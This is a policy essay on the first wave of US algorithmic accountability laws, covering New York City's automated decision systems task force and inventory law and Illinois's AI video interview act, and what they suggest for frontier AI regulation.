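# What the first algorithmic accountability laws teach frontier AI regulation

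## The first wave of algorithm laws and how to judge them

Between 2017 and about 2023, American cities, states and members of Congress wrote their first bills on software used in decisions about people, such as scores that judges read before sentencing, formulas that set how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, and tools that rank job applicants. Some of the bills became law, and many died without a final vote. The term "first wave" appears in the subtitle of *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* (2021), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership of how governments carried out their early rules on public-sector algorithms. According to Computer Weekly, it covered more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments in Europe and North America. Several of the American bills also applied to private employers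 and to the companies that sell them software.

Lawmakers have since turned to frontier AI, the largest general-purpose models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Frontier AI regulation deals with catastrophes that such a model might cause or help somebody to cause. It requires the few companies that build these models to publish safety plans and report incidents, and in Illinois also to hire auditors. Illinois followed California and New York in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modelled on theirs and complained that Congress and the president had passed nothing similar (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

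### Automated decision systems, developers and deployers

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps to make, a decision about a person. Its output may be a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Definitions differ on whether the term still applies when a human makes the final decision. Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, a paper for a New York privacy group, describes systems that decide or predict "without human involvement". The definition that advocates proposed to the city in August 2018, which Greyerbiehl also quotes, covers any software or process that "aims to aid or replace human decision making". A judge who consults a risk score before sentencing is using an automated decision system under the second definition but arguably not under the first. A law that adopts the narrower definition leaves out much of the software that started the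 debate.

A system's developer builds it, and its deployer uses it on people. The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a score for how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections deployed it. Occasionally one body does both. The crime lab of New York City's medical examiner wrote its own software for analysing difficult DNA samples and used it in thousands of criminal cases.

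Often one party knows how a system works while another deals with the people it affects, so it matters a good deal which of them a law regulates. When Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, the district could not see the source code and admitted that it never checked the scores. It could not have explained them even if a law had required it to. Developers, in turn, may not know how their systems are used. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, yet judges were reading its scores at sentencing hearings.

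### What moved lawmakers to act

COMPAS became the best-known case through ProPublica's May 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*. Reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had been labeled higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant the same for both races. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) explained in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* how both sides' numbers could be right. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended, consistent with Northpointe's argument. But black defendants in the data reoffended more often overall (52% against 39%), so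 a score that means the same for both races puts a larger share of them in the higher-risk group, including more who will not reoffend. While the overall rates differ, no score can both mean the same for each race and wrongly label the same share of each as higher-risk, so a legislature that requires a check for bias has to choose which test it means.

Meanwhile, people were going to court to find out how the software worked. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge cited his high COMPAS scores, among other reasons, when he ruled out probation and imposed consecutive sentences with six years of confinement in total. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the vendor kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016)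 and allowed judges to consider such scores within limits. The formula stayed secret, but the scores now had to come with written warnings, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported.

Teachers in Houston did better. Their district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by SAS's scores, which compared the growth in students' test results with a statewide average. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had "no meaningful way" to ensure their scores were calculated correctly. The district itself had explained that correcting one teacher's score could change all the others. Smith threw out the teachers' other claims but let them go to trial on procedural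 due process, the constitutional right to a fair hearing before the state takes something away. The two sides settled that autumn, and Education Week (2017) counted the case as one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions had filed nationwide.

The largest cases involved public benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that flagged more than 50,000 possible fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and a first state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 wrongly accused people until January 2024. In Arkansas, officials replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm in 2016 to set home-care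 hours for about 8,000 Medicaid recipients. The disabled people who sued said that they lost 43% of their hours on average, and the state's highest court upheld a temporary order in their favour, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 a judge barred the formula altogether until the state adopted it properly, because officials had not given the public adequate notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

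The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) sets out what lawyers and experts from several of these cases had learned by the time they met in New York that June. Nobody knew that the Arkansas system mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes until the lawsuit let experts examine the code. The cases took so much money and time that few people could bring one. The winning arguments also rested largely on due process and public notice, which bind governments. A job applicant rejected through a private company's ranking tool could still sue for discrimination, but had no comparable right to learn how the tool worked, or even that the company had used one.

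Legislation could fill those gaps. James Vacca, a New York City Council member from the Bronx, introduced a bill in August 2017 that he said was inspired by ProPublica's COMPAS investigation. Fordham IPLJ's *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms* (2018) describes the bill as one of the first of its kind in a major American city. Legislators elsewhere soon turned to hiring. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* lists a 2019 Illinois law on video interviews and a Maryland law on facial recognition in job interviews, along with proposals in California and Washington, DC.

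### Where a duty can get lost

A bill's sponsor writes the first definitions and decides whom the duties will bind. If the bill gets no vote before the legislative session ends, it lapses and the sponsor has to start again. That happened to the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced in February 2022. *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rates the 2022 version as an improvement on the 2019 text, but the bill still lacked the votes to pass.

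Most bills go first to a committee, whose chair can let one die by never scheduling a vote. Agencies and companies that would have to comply make their case at committee hearings. Vacca's bill changed substantially at this stage. It would have added 71 words to the city's open data law, requiring agencies to publish the source code of their decision software and let the public test it. NYU ITP's *A case for clarity in the age of algorithmic injustice* reports that at a crowded hearing in October 2017, the city's technology department urged caution, as did Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* reports that the mayor's office raised privacy and cybersecurity concerns; Greyerbiehl instead mentions the city's contracts with vendors. Whichever concern mattered more, the council dropped the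 source-code requirement and created a task force. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the task force's jobs included recommending whether the city should make algorithms public at all. The council passed the new version unanimously, and it became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

After a law passes, an agency often has to write rules that define its terms, and those rules can greatly narrow the law without changing its text. The rules for New York City's hiring law, for example, set how much weight an employer must give a score before the law covers the tool. Legislators can also postpone the effective date, sometimes more than once, while opponents press for changes. In August 2025, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) still listed Colorado's duty of "reasonable care" against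 algorithmic discrimination among the obligations due to start in 2026, but the duty never took effect. The state repealed and replaced its act on May 14, 2026, with a new compliance date of January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favorably, as a shift in focus from the technology to its results.

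A law that takes effect still needs somebody to enforce it. Officials may have no budget for the work, or may wait for complaints from people who do not know that software judged them. Legislators can guard against idle officials with a private right of action, which lets affected people sue under the law. Businesses usually fight hard against this clause because it exposes them to many plaintiffs at once, and sponsors often drop it to win votes. Colorado's legislators left enforcement of the 2024 act to the attorney general alone.

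The last danger is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from legislating on a subject. Congress can do this to the states, and a state can do it to its cities. A preempting statute can override a local law that works well without having to replace it with anything comparable.

### Three stages: enacted, in operation, observable effect

Because a duty can disappear at so many points, knowing that a law passed tells us little about it. We can judge it better by which of three stages it has reached. A law is *enacted* once it has passed, and the statute book is enough to prove it. It is *in operation* when its duties apply and somebody administers them. The evidence for this is more scattered and includes final rules, staff and a budget, a way to file complaints, and reports that regulated parties have submitted.

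The third stage, *observable effect*, is reached when outsiders can see that the law changed conduct or produced information. A public list of an agency's systems would count, as would a posted audit, a fine, or a company's withdrawal of a tool citing the law. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) treats a person or body as accountable to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the voting public, if the forum can demand information, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. A posted notice that nobody may question is an observable effect, but a weak one, because it meets only the first of these conditions.

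This stage is hard to judge because conduct can change for other reasons. Houston's school district told the court that it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, well before the ruling of May 2017, and was still considering similar products, including SAS's. Either the lawsuit or the cost may have prompted the decision. A law can also change conduct without outsiders noticing. Kun cites the political scientist Mark Bovens, who observed that people adjust their conduct when they expect a bad verdict, so an employer might quietly drop a dubious tool to avoid an audit. Judging laws by the third stage therefore probably understates what they achieve. But legislators who cannot see any result have little to go on when they decide whether to keep, amend or copy a law.

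The table sets out the main cases. In it, a bias audit is a statistical check of how often a hiring tool favours people of each sex and race, and an impact assessment is a written analysis of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards.

| Law or bill | Tool used | Who is regulated | Who enforces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City task force law (2018) | Study body | City agencies | Nobody; the task force could only recommend | A report in 2019, without a list of the city's systems |
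| Illinois video interview law (in force 2020) | Notice and consent, later also self-reported data | Employers | No agency named in the law | In operation, with little to observe |
| New York City hiring audit law (2021) | Bias audit and notice | Employers and employment agencies | City consumer and worker protection department | In operation, with few public audits |
| Washington State bills | Inventory and impact assessment | State agencies | State technology officials | Never enacted |
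| California bills | Impact assessment | Developers and deployers | State officials | Never enacted |
| Federal Algorithmic Accountability Act (2019, 2022) | Impact assessment | Large companies | Federal Trade Commission | Never enacted |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Duty of care, with impact assessments | Developers and deployers | State attorney general | Repealed before it took effect |

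## Study bodies and public inventories: New York City's task force and what followed

A study body is the mildest tool a legislature can choose. Its members write recommendations and disband, and the agencies they study can carry on as before. A public inventory goes further by requiring agencies to disclose the systems they use. New York City tried a task force first and then an inventory, and several people involved in the task force later published accounts of what went wrong.

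### How the bill lost its duties

James Vacca became interested in algorithms because he felt that his local police precinct in the Bronx could not explain the "criteria and formula" behind its staffing decisions, according to ArtsJournal's *New York City’s Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017), by Julia Powles, a Cornell Tech researcher who testified on his bill. The bill would have required agencies to publish source code, and also to accept data sets from the public, run them through their algorithms and return the results, according to Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*. Someone could have submitted an invented household to a benefits formula, then changed one detail to see whether the award changed. For people who cannot read code, this would probably have been more useful than the source code.

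Most of the resistance was to publishing the code. City officials told the council that the bill covered the inner workings of all city software. Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) reports that they also called code "such a small part of decision-making", since algorithms only supplement the judgement of agency staff. Tech:NYC called the bill "unworkable" because it could force companies to publish confidential information. Some policy experts worried that people would learn to game the benefits system. Technologists who work on open-source software disagreed, testifying that openness helps people find flaws and can improve security.

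The mayor's spokeswoman, Freddi Goldstein, told Powles that publishing a contractor's proprietary information would breach the city's agreements and discourage other companies from ever working with the city. This was a serious objection for contracts already signed, but it is much weaker for future contracts, whose terms the city can negotiate. Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor who had studied city contracts for predictive algorithms, pointed out that New York is the biggest customer many of these vendors will ever get.

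Powles and two Cornell Tech colleagues proposed a compromise that stopped short of disclosing full source code and emphasized the data that drives the systems. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes another compromise, from the council's own drafts that autumn. The AI Now Institute published the report as a "shadow report", a review of a government process by outside groups. That council draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in city agencies, with its purpose and the decisions it assisted. He would also have had to publish either a plan for releasing technical information about each system or a statement of what prevented him from doing so. Powles mentions an intermediate draft that would have compelled agencies to report to the task force, and writes that the administration rejected it.

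On December 7, 2017, the council's technology committee removed every disclosure duty and kept only the task force. The full council passed the amended bill four days later, and Vacca left office that month because of term limits. Losing the list of names and purposes probably mattered more than losing the source code. Such a list exposes no code and gives a fraudster very little to work with, so the main objections to Vacca's first bill hardly applied to it. Without the list, the task force would depend on agencies to volunteer what they were using.

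### What Local Law 49 required

The bill became Local Law 49 of 2018. Its final text, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), gave the mayor 120 days to convene a task force whose members he or his designee would choose. The task force then had 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects, including how a person could get an explanation of a decision and whether agencies could archive old systems and their data. The law covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints.

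A clause near the end of the law made the task force's recommendations non-binding. It also exempted disclosures that would break another law, interfere with police operations, endanger public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. Richardson criticises these exemptions as too broad because they let agencies judge for themselves what they may withhold. A more basic gap was that no other clause required agencies to give the task force anything, so an agency could decline to answer without needing an exemption.

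### The task force at work

Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the task force in May 2018. It later listed 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). The co-chairs and six of the members worked for the city, including a deputy police commissioner. The other 11 members came from outside city government, including computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, Solon Barocas of Cornell and Microsoft Research, AI Now Institute co-founder Meredith Whittaker, and Julie Samuels, who ran Tech:NYC.

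Outsiders were therefore in the majority, but they had little control. The task force worked by consensus, so city officials could keep a recommendation out of the report by not agreeing to it. City staff also ran the process. Greyerbiehl writes that officials presented members with plans and agendas already settled. At first an outside body, the Jain Family Foundation, supplied draft language and policy documents for members to ratify, but this ended after members raised concerns.

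The members began by debating the definition of an automated decision system and never settled it. Local Law 49 defined the term as any computerized algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions". Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet that adds up figures for an official. Albert Fox Cahn, a civil rights lawyer who sat in for one of the members until January 2019, recounts the argument in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. City officials warned that building a pivot table could require approval from several agencies, and they wanted to confine the task force to algorithms and advanced machine learning. Cahn objected that some of the most powerful automation in government still runs on Excel or simple scripts. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that Whittaker argued for judging a system by its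 context and purpose, so that a spreadsheet could count.

Whittaker's argument was stronger. A formula that weighs factors for benefit eligibility can seriously harm a family, whatever software it runs in. The law also addressed the worry about pivot tables. It called for recommendations on "agency automated decision systems", a narrower term for systems behind rules, policies or actions "that impact the public", which excludes many spreadsheets. In May 2019 the task force published a checklist for deciding which systems counted, and members openly disagreed about it at a public forum that month.

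Meanwhile, members kept asking which systems the city used. On April 4, 2019, almost eleven months after the mayor announced the task force, two of them, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), told the council that the city "has not identified even a single system" (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). The city had suggested only the day before that two examples might follow at an unspecified date. It had cited privacy and security concerns, but they replied that nobody could weigh those concerns without basic details of actual systems.

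The task force had begun work on a form, called an "ADS Card", on which developers and operators would record such details about a system. According to the testimony, the city had the members abandon it at the start of 2019, for reasons that remained unclear. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to give members legal authority to demand them. Jeff Thamkittikasem, who chaired the task force, testified at the same hearing that the city did not plan to produce a list for the members or the public. A week later the AI Now Institute published its own list, compiled from press reports and public documents.

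Accounts differ on whether the city could have done better. Cahn claims that the city already held performance data and training details for dozens of systems and withheld them. A city spokesman answered that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen sessions and had "completely misrepresented the facts", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*. That reply casts doubt on how much Cahn saw, but it does not address his claim about the records or weaken the testimony of Stoyanovich and Barocas, who were still members. The city eventually agreed on a procedure for legal review, and the task force looked at four examples from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

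Some of the problems the task force could have worked on were already public. In AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019), the institute described an error in the city's school-matching system that had sent false rejections to 144 students. Families could appeal a school assignment only on set grounds, such as medical hardship, and an algorithmic error was not one of them. The task force could have recommended changing that rule without settling any definition. In the same collection, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, described suing the police department after it refused to release records about its crime-prediction software. It took a little over a year to get a court order and almost another year to get some of the documents.

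The public had limited opportunities to take part. The task force held two forums at New York Law School in Manhattan, in April and May 2019. Invited experts spoke for the first two hours of the April forum, and only task force members could question them. The last hour was for the public, but Richardson reports that the chairs ended it 30 minutes early after a series of pointed questions. At the May forum, advocates brought prepared questions, and several outside members openly complained about the city's secrecy. The task force also reports holding six smaller community sessions across the five boroughs. According to Richardson, its website did not advertise the summer meetings, and the only notices of the Queens meeting were at the library that hosted it and on a council member's Twitter account.

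### The official report and the shadow report

The task force's report came out on November 19, 2019. It recommended a new central office, which it called only an "Organizational Structure", to guide agencies in their use of automated decision systems. Most of the other recommendations were tasks for this office. The shadow report followed on December 4, with the support of more than 20 organisations. Its contributors wrote it before seeing the official report, so it does not assess the city's recommendations, but it answers the same questions from Local Law 49.

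| Question in Local Law 49 | Task force's answer | Shadow report's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems should the rules cover? | The new office should write guidelines for picking out high-priority systems; the report suggests factors to consider | A definition, and a public record of the systems covered and excluded, with a way to challenge exclusions |
| How does a person get an explanation? | The new office should write guidelines for agencies and run an online portal for questions | Agencies should reply within 20 days, or five business days on critical matters such as benefits |
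| How does the city check for disproportionate impact? | The new office should develop ways to assess it | Each agency should adopt a standard suited to the system; the example offered is a four-fifths threshold |
| What happens when a system harms a group? | Officials should meet promptly and draw up an action plan | Agencies should stop using it if a comparable manual process exists, or else redesign it with the people affected |
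| What should the city publish? | Reports on the highest-priority systems first, where the law permits | Source code with plain-language explanations, including paper copies in public libraries |

The last answer in the shadow report's column is from PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019). It goes back to Vacca's original bill, and the city would surely have raised the same objections to it. The contributors could also be specific more easily than the task force, since they largely agreed with one another and needed no agency's approval. Even so, the deadlines and the right to challenge an exclusion show that it was possible to answer the law's questions concretely in 2019.

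The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force acknowledged that consensus sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity". Some members had wanted agencies to report detailed facts about each system, including the reason for using it and any evaluations. Some had wanted the new office to have enforcement powers. Others disagreed, and the task force dropped both ideas. The report listed difficulties with archiving, the sixth subject in the law, and left most of the question for later.

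*New York City Created A Task Force* (WNYC, 2019) quotes Whittaker as saying that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". She thought the proposed office would have very little authority. City Hall's spokeswoman, Laura Feyer, conceded that not everyone had agreed on every issue but claimed an "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations". She also pointed to the four examples that the members had reviewed. The consensus was real but limited. The claim that the recommendations were actionable is harder to accept, because they mostly left the rules to be worked out by an office that did not yet exist.

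### From an algorithms officer to an annual list

De Blasio acted on the main recommendation the day the report came out, issuing an executive order that created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations. Richardson told Nextgov that the move was an effort "to seem like they did something". Greyerbiehl, writing in February 2020, found no budget for the post and no guarantee that its holder would get a complete list of the city's systems.

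The post ended soon after de Blasio left office, when another executive order in 2022 set up the Office of Technology and Innovation, which took over the officer's responsibilities. Alex Foard, an official of that office, explained the change at a council hearing in October 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024), a page from a guide to the city's public proceedings.

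The council took about four years to enact a requirement to list systems much like the one it dropped from Vacca's bill in 2017. On November 26, 2019, a week after the task force reported, Peter Koo, a former chair of the council's technology committee, introduced a bill requiring annual reports on the systems that agencies use. It became Local Law 35 of 2022.

Local Law 35 requires agencies to report any algorithmic tool they used at least once in the calendar year, and the city publishes the results by the end of March. Each entry gives the tool's commercial name, its purpose and the type of data it collects. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024), agencies need not disclose what they paid, and the law does not explicitly require them to report contract terms or the names of subcontractors. The published entries therefore contain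 little information about the vendor relationships that worried the council in 2017, when Vacca complained that he could not find out how much the city spent on algorithms.

Local Law 35 has produced information, though, which puts it ahead of Local Law 49 by the test of observable effect. The lists of algorithmic tools go back to 2020 because the executive order had already started the reporting. For the 2023 list, the Office of Technology and Innovation worked with 45 agencies and then invited 24 more offices to take part, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The city releases the lists as open data. The 2025 list has more agencies and tools than any earlier one, according to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). City & State (2026) found entries ranging from ChatGPT to decades-old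 models that match ambulance crews with the nearest hospital.

Outsiders still cannot tell how many tools the inventory omits. Foard told the council that compliance had been 100% in all four years up to then, but that can mean little more than that every agency responded, because the city relies on agencies to identify their own tools. Reports for years before 2023 gave both the number of tools agencies had identified and the number they reported, and the difference gave a rough idea of how much they were leaving out. When Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why the first figure had disappeared, Foard attributed it to the switch from the executive order to Local Law 35. A record-high count is also ambiguous, because agencies may be using more tools or reporting them more fully, or the city may be asking more offices.

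### The state comptroller's audits and a new office

The most systematic outside check came from the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. He audited how a sample of city agencies, including the child welfare, police, education and buildings departments, governed their AI between January 2019 and November 2022. His 2023 report found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". A follow-up by his staff found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

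According to the follow-up, the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, formed a steering committee and begun developing a risk-assessment process. But DiNapoli said the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for public concerns. Some of the risk assessments were voluntary for agencies. The city cited its record list under Local Law 35 in reply, but this does not answer the criticism, because a list can grow every year and still be incomplete.

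The task force's members agreed to recommend a portal for questions and comments about specific decisions. More than six years later, the city still lacked a process for public concerns, and the comptroller was asking for something similar to the portal. Local Law 49 did not require anyone to act on the recommendation or explain why they had not.

The council has since tried to make the work permanent. On November 25, 2025, its technology committee held a hearing on a bill for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, as tldrgov's *Committee on Technology* (2025) lists, and the council passed legislation creating the office before the end of the year. The office is to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. These duties resemble those the task force proposed for its "Organizational Structure", but they are now in a statute, so a new mayor cannot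 remove them by executive order. The administration had until June 2026 to create the office. That summer, City Hall told City & State that the budget had six positions for the office and that the work was moving ahead, but announced no further plans.

At almost the same time, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered another study, in which the city's technology department must examine how algorithmic tools affect city employees, both in hiring and in their daily work. The department must report within three months of completing the study, but the law sets no deadline for completing it, whereas Local Law 49 had an 18-month limit. The new law expires once the department submits its report, and like Local Law 49, it doesn't require anyone to respond to the report.

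### When study leads to rules

Nextgov reported that by late 2019 Seattle was updating a public list of surveillance technologies and some other systems every quarter, while Portland, Oregon, had discussed oversight without making an inventory. Idaho skipped the study and legislated on a single use. Its 2019 law on pretrial risk assessments, the scores that help judges decide whom to release before trial, prohibits vendors from claiming trade secrecy, according to the AI Now Institute's comments. The same claim had helped defeat Vacca's bill. Idaho's legislators had an easier task because they could name the tool instead of defining automated decision systems in general. A narrow law covers fewer systems, though, and the existence of the ban does not prove that defendants have used it.

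New York's task force seems mainly to have confirmed a need that the city council had already recognised. The council's 2017 drafts included a clause requiring a list, and the task force spent 18 months showing that the clause had been necessary. A more favourable reading is that the task force prepared the way for Local Law 35, because its members' fight over the missing list brought hearings and press coverage, and Koo introduced his bill within days of the report. This reading has some support, since de Blasio's administration opposed the clause and the council might not have passed it over his objections.

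A study body makes sense when legislators do not yet know enough to write a rule and the people they appoint can find out. In New York, the agencies that a rule would have bound had the missing information, and Local Law 49 gave the task force no means of getting it. A power to demand documents would have helped, as would a requirement that the mayor accept or reject each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, so that the council could hold him to his answers. Instead, the law required the mayor to post the report online within ten days and dissolved the task force 60 days after it reported. By then Vacca, who might have followed up on the report, had been out of office for two years.

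The task force's mandate also covered only the city's own agencies. In 2019 two tenants of the Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn testified at its second forum about their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance. Two people from the task force met with the tenants' association, but the report could only list private companies' systems among the topics for others to consider.

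## Notice, consent and self-reported data: Illinois's video interview law

Illinois legislators began by regulating one practice of private employers. Some companies ask applicants to answer interview questions alone on camera, and software may then score the recording. The Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since January 2020, requires employers to tell applicants about the software and get their consent. Since 2022 it has also required some employers to send the state data on the race of the applicants they accept and reject. No employer sent this data in the first three years of the requirement.

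### The duties, from invitation to deletion

The *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (Illinois Compiled Statutes, 2023) applies when an employer asks applicants to record video interviews, uses AI to analyse the recordings, and is considering people for positions based in Illinois. Before asking for a video, the employer must notify each applicant that AI may analyse the interview and consider the applicant's fitness for the job. It must also explain how the AI works and what "general types of characteristics" it uses, and get the applicant's consent to evaluation by the program "as described in the information provided". An employer that described an analysis of word choice and later added one of facial expressions would arguably have to ask for consent again.

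A few sentences could satisfy the duty to explain, although it looks like the most demanding of the three. An employer might write that the software compares an applicant's answers and tone of voice with those of successful employees. It need not disclose how much weight each characteristic carries, how often the software is wrong, or what score the applicant received. The duty also falls on the employer, which may understand the software no better than Houston's school district understood its teacher scores, and the act gives employers no right to information from the developer.

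Employers may not use AI to evaluate applicants who refuse consent, but the act does not require employers to consider them in some other way. Applicants who refuse may therefore lose their chance at the job, so those who need it have little choice but to consent.

After recording an interview, the employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant, which allows it to use an outside software company. If the applicant asks for deletion, the employer has 30 days to delete the interview and to instruct everyone who received a copy to do the same, including backups. Recipients must comply, and this is the only duty the act places directly on software companies. Without a request, the employer can keep the video indefinitely. The deletion clause covers only the videos and does not mention scores that the software has already derived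 from them.

The act does not define artificial intelligence. Illinois avoided the argument over definitions that had divided New York's task force, and in effect left each employer to decide what counts as AI. A company whose software counts keywords in a transcript can decide that this is not AI and send no notice. The act also sets no penalty, names no agency to enforce the notice and consent duties, and gives applicants no express right to sue. An applicant who receives no notice has no designated place to complain, and probably no reason to suspect that a notice was due.

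### Counting who gets through

In 2021, the Illinois General Assembly added a reporting duty through *Public Act 102-0047*. An employer that relies "solely" on AI analysis of a video interview to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview must collect data on the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and do not get that invitation, and of those it hires. By December 31 each year, the employer must send the figures for the 12 months ending November 30 to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity. By the following July 1, the department must report to the governor and the legislature whether the data disclose "a racial bias in the use of artificial intelligence".

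It is hard to tell from the reported data whether an employer's AI is racially biased. If an employer reports that 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 black applicants got an interview in person, the second rate is 70% of the first, but the amendment does not set a threshold at which a gap counts as bias. It also does not require information that would help to explain the gap, such as the jobs involved or the applicants' qualifications. The dispute over COMPAS had already shown that a score can pass one reasonable test of bias and fail another. Illinois's amendment leaves the choice of test to the state's commerce department, whereas New York City's hiring law, passed the same year, specifies a calculation and requires an independent auditor to perform it. The amendment also does not require employers to report applicants' sex, age or disability.

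### Three years without data

The department has not yet had to choose a test. In June 2023 its director, Kristin Richards, told legislators that it had received no data for the year ending November 2022, the first year the duty covered (Richards (2023)). Richards (2024) reported the same for the following year, as did the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the year ending November 2024. The public catalogue entry for the department's June 2026 report describes what employers must submit but does not mention any submissions.

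One possible explanation is that no employer is covered. HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews, has provided some evidence for this. In a lawsuit discussed below, a former senior executive declared that its software for analysing applicants is an optional add-on that most customers do not use. He made the declaration while the company was trying to get the case dismissed, and even a minority of its customers could include many employers. But his declaration suggests that recording interviews is much more common than scoring them automatically.

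The word "solely" also excludes many employers that do use scores. If a recruiter glances at the software's ranking before sending invitations, the employer can say that a human made the decision. The word is less clear when a recruiter watches only the highest-scoring videos, because a human decides on those applicants but software alone rejects the rest. An employer could in good faith read the amendment either way. The phrase "in-person interview" may narrow the duty further, because a company whose next round is a live video call can argue that the call is not the step the law describes.

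Employers sometimes let software reject applicants without human review. Perkins Coie's *Growing Regulation of AI-Based Employment Decision Tools* describes how iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over, according to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. One applicant discovered this by reapplying with a later birthdate and getting an interview. The company settled in August 2023 for $365,000. Its software screened applications, so the case does not show that any employer relies solely on scored videos, but it is a reason not to assume that none do.

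Employers may also be unaware of the duty. The amendment does not require the department to inform them, and a company based elsewhere that hires a few people in Illinois could easily miss it. Others may know about the duty but choose not to comply, because reporting a racial gap would give a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence and the act sets no fine for not reporting. Lawyers might tell even a company that wanted to comply that the word "solely" gave it a respectable reason not to.

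All three explanations would result in an empty file, so we cannot tell from the reports which are correct. None of the reports mentions a survey of employers or an inquiry to vendors. This is *null compliance*, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law because the regulated party decides whether the law covers it. New York City's inventory of algorithms has a similar weakness because agencies identify their own tools, but the city at least knows which agencies it asked and which answered.

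A small change to the amendment would have made a count of zero more informative. Legislators could have required a short filing from every employer that uses AI to analyse interviews, including those that leave the final choice to a recruiter. The department would then have had a list of these employers and a statement from each that it could check later. Legislators could also have required vendors to name their customers in Illinois, or paid for an outside check, similar to the independent audits that the state's 2026 frontier law requires of the largest AI developers.

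### HireVue drops facial analysis

The act could have had an effect even if the file is empty, because a company might have dropped a dubious tool to avoid describing it to applicants. The best-known possible example is HireVue, which once scored applicants' facial expressions along with what they said. According to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, published by SHRM, an association of human resources managers, the company stopped doing so in March 2020, two months after the Illinois act took effect. It did not announce the change until January 2021.

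The timing is consistent with the act having prompted HireVue to drop facial analysis. An employer that had to tell applicants that software would judge their faces might well have asked its vendor for something less alarming. But the act did not prohibit facial analysis, and it applied only to jobs in Illinois, while HireVue dropped the feature from its assessments generally. HireVue said its research had found that analysing language had become better at predicting performance, so that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value".

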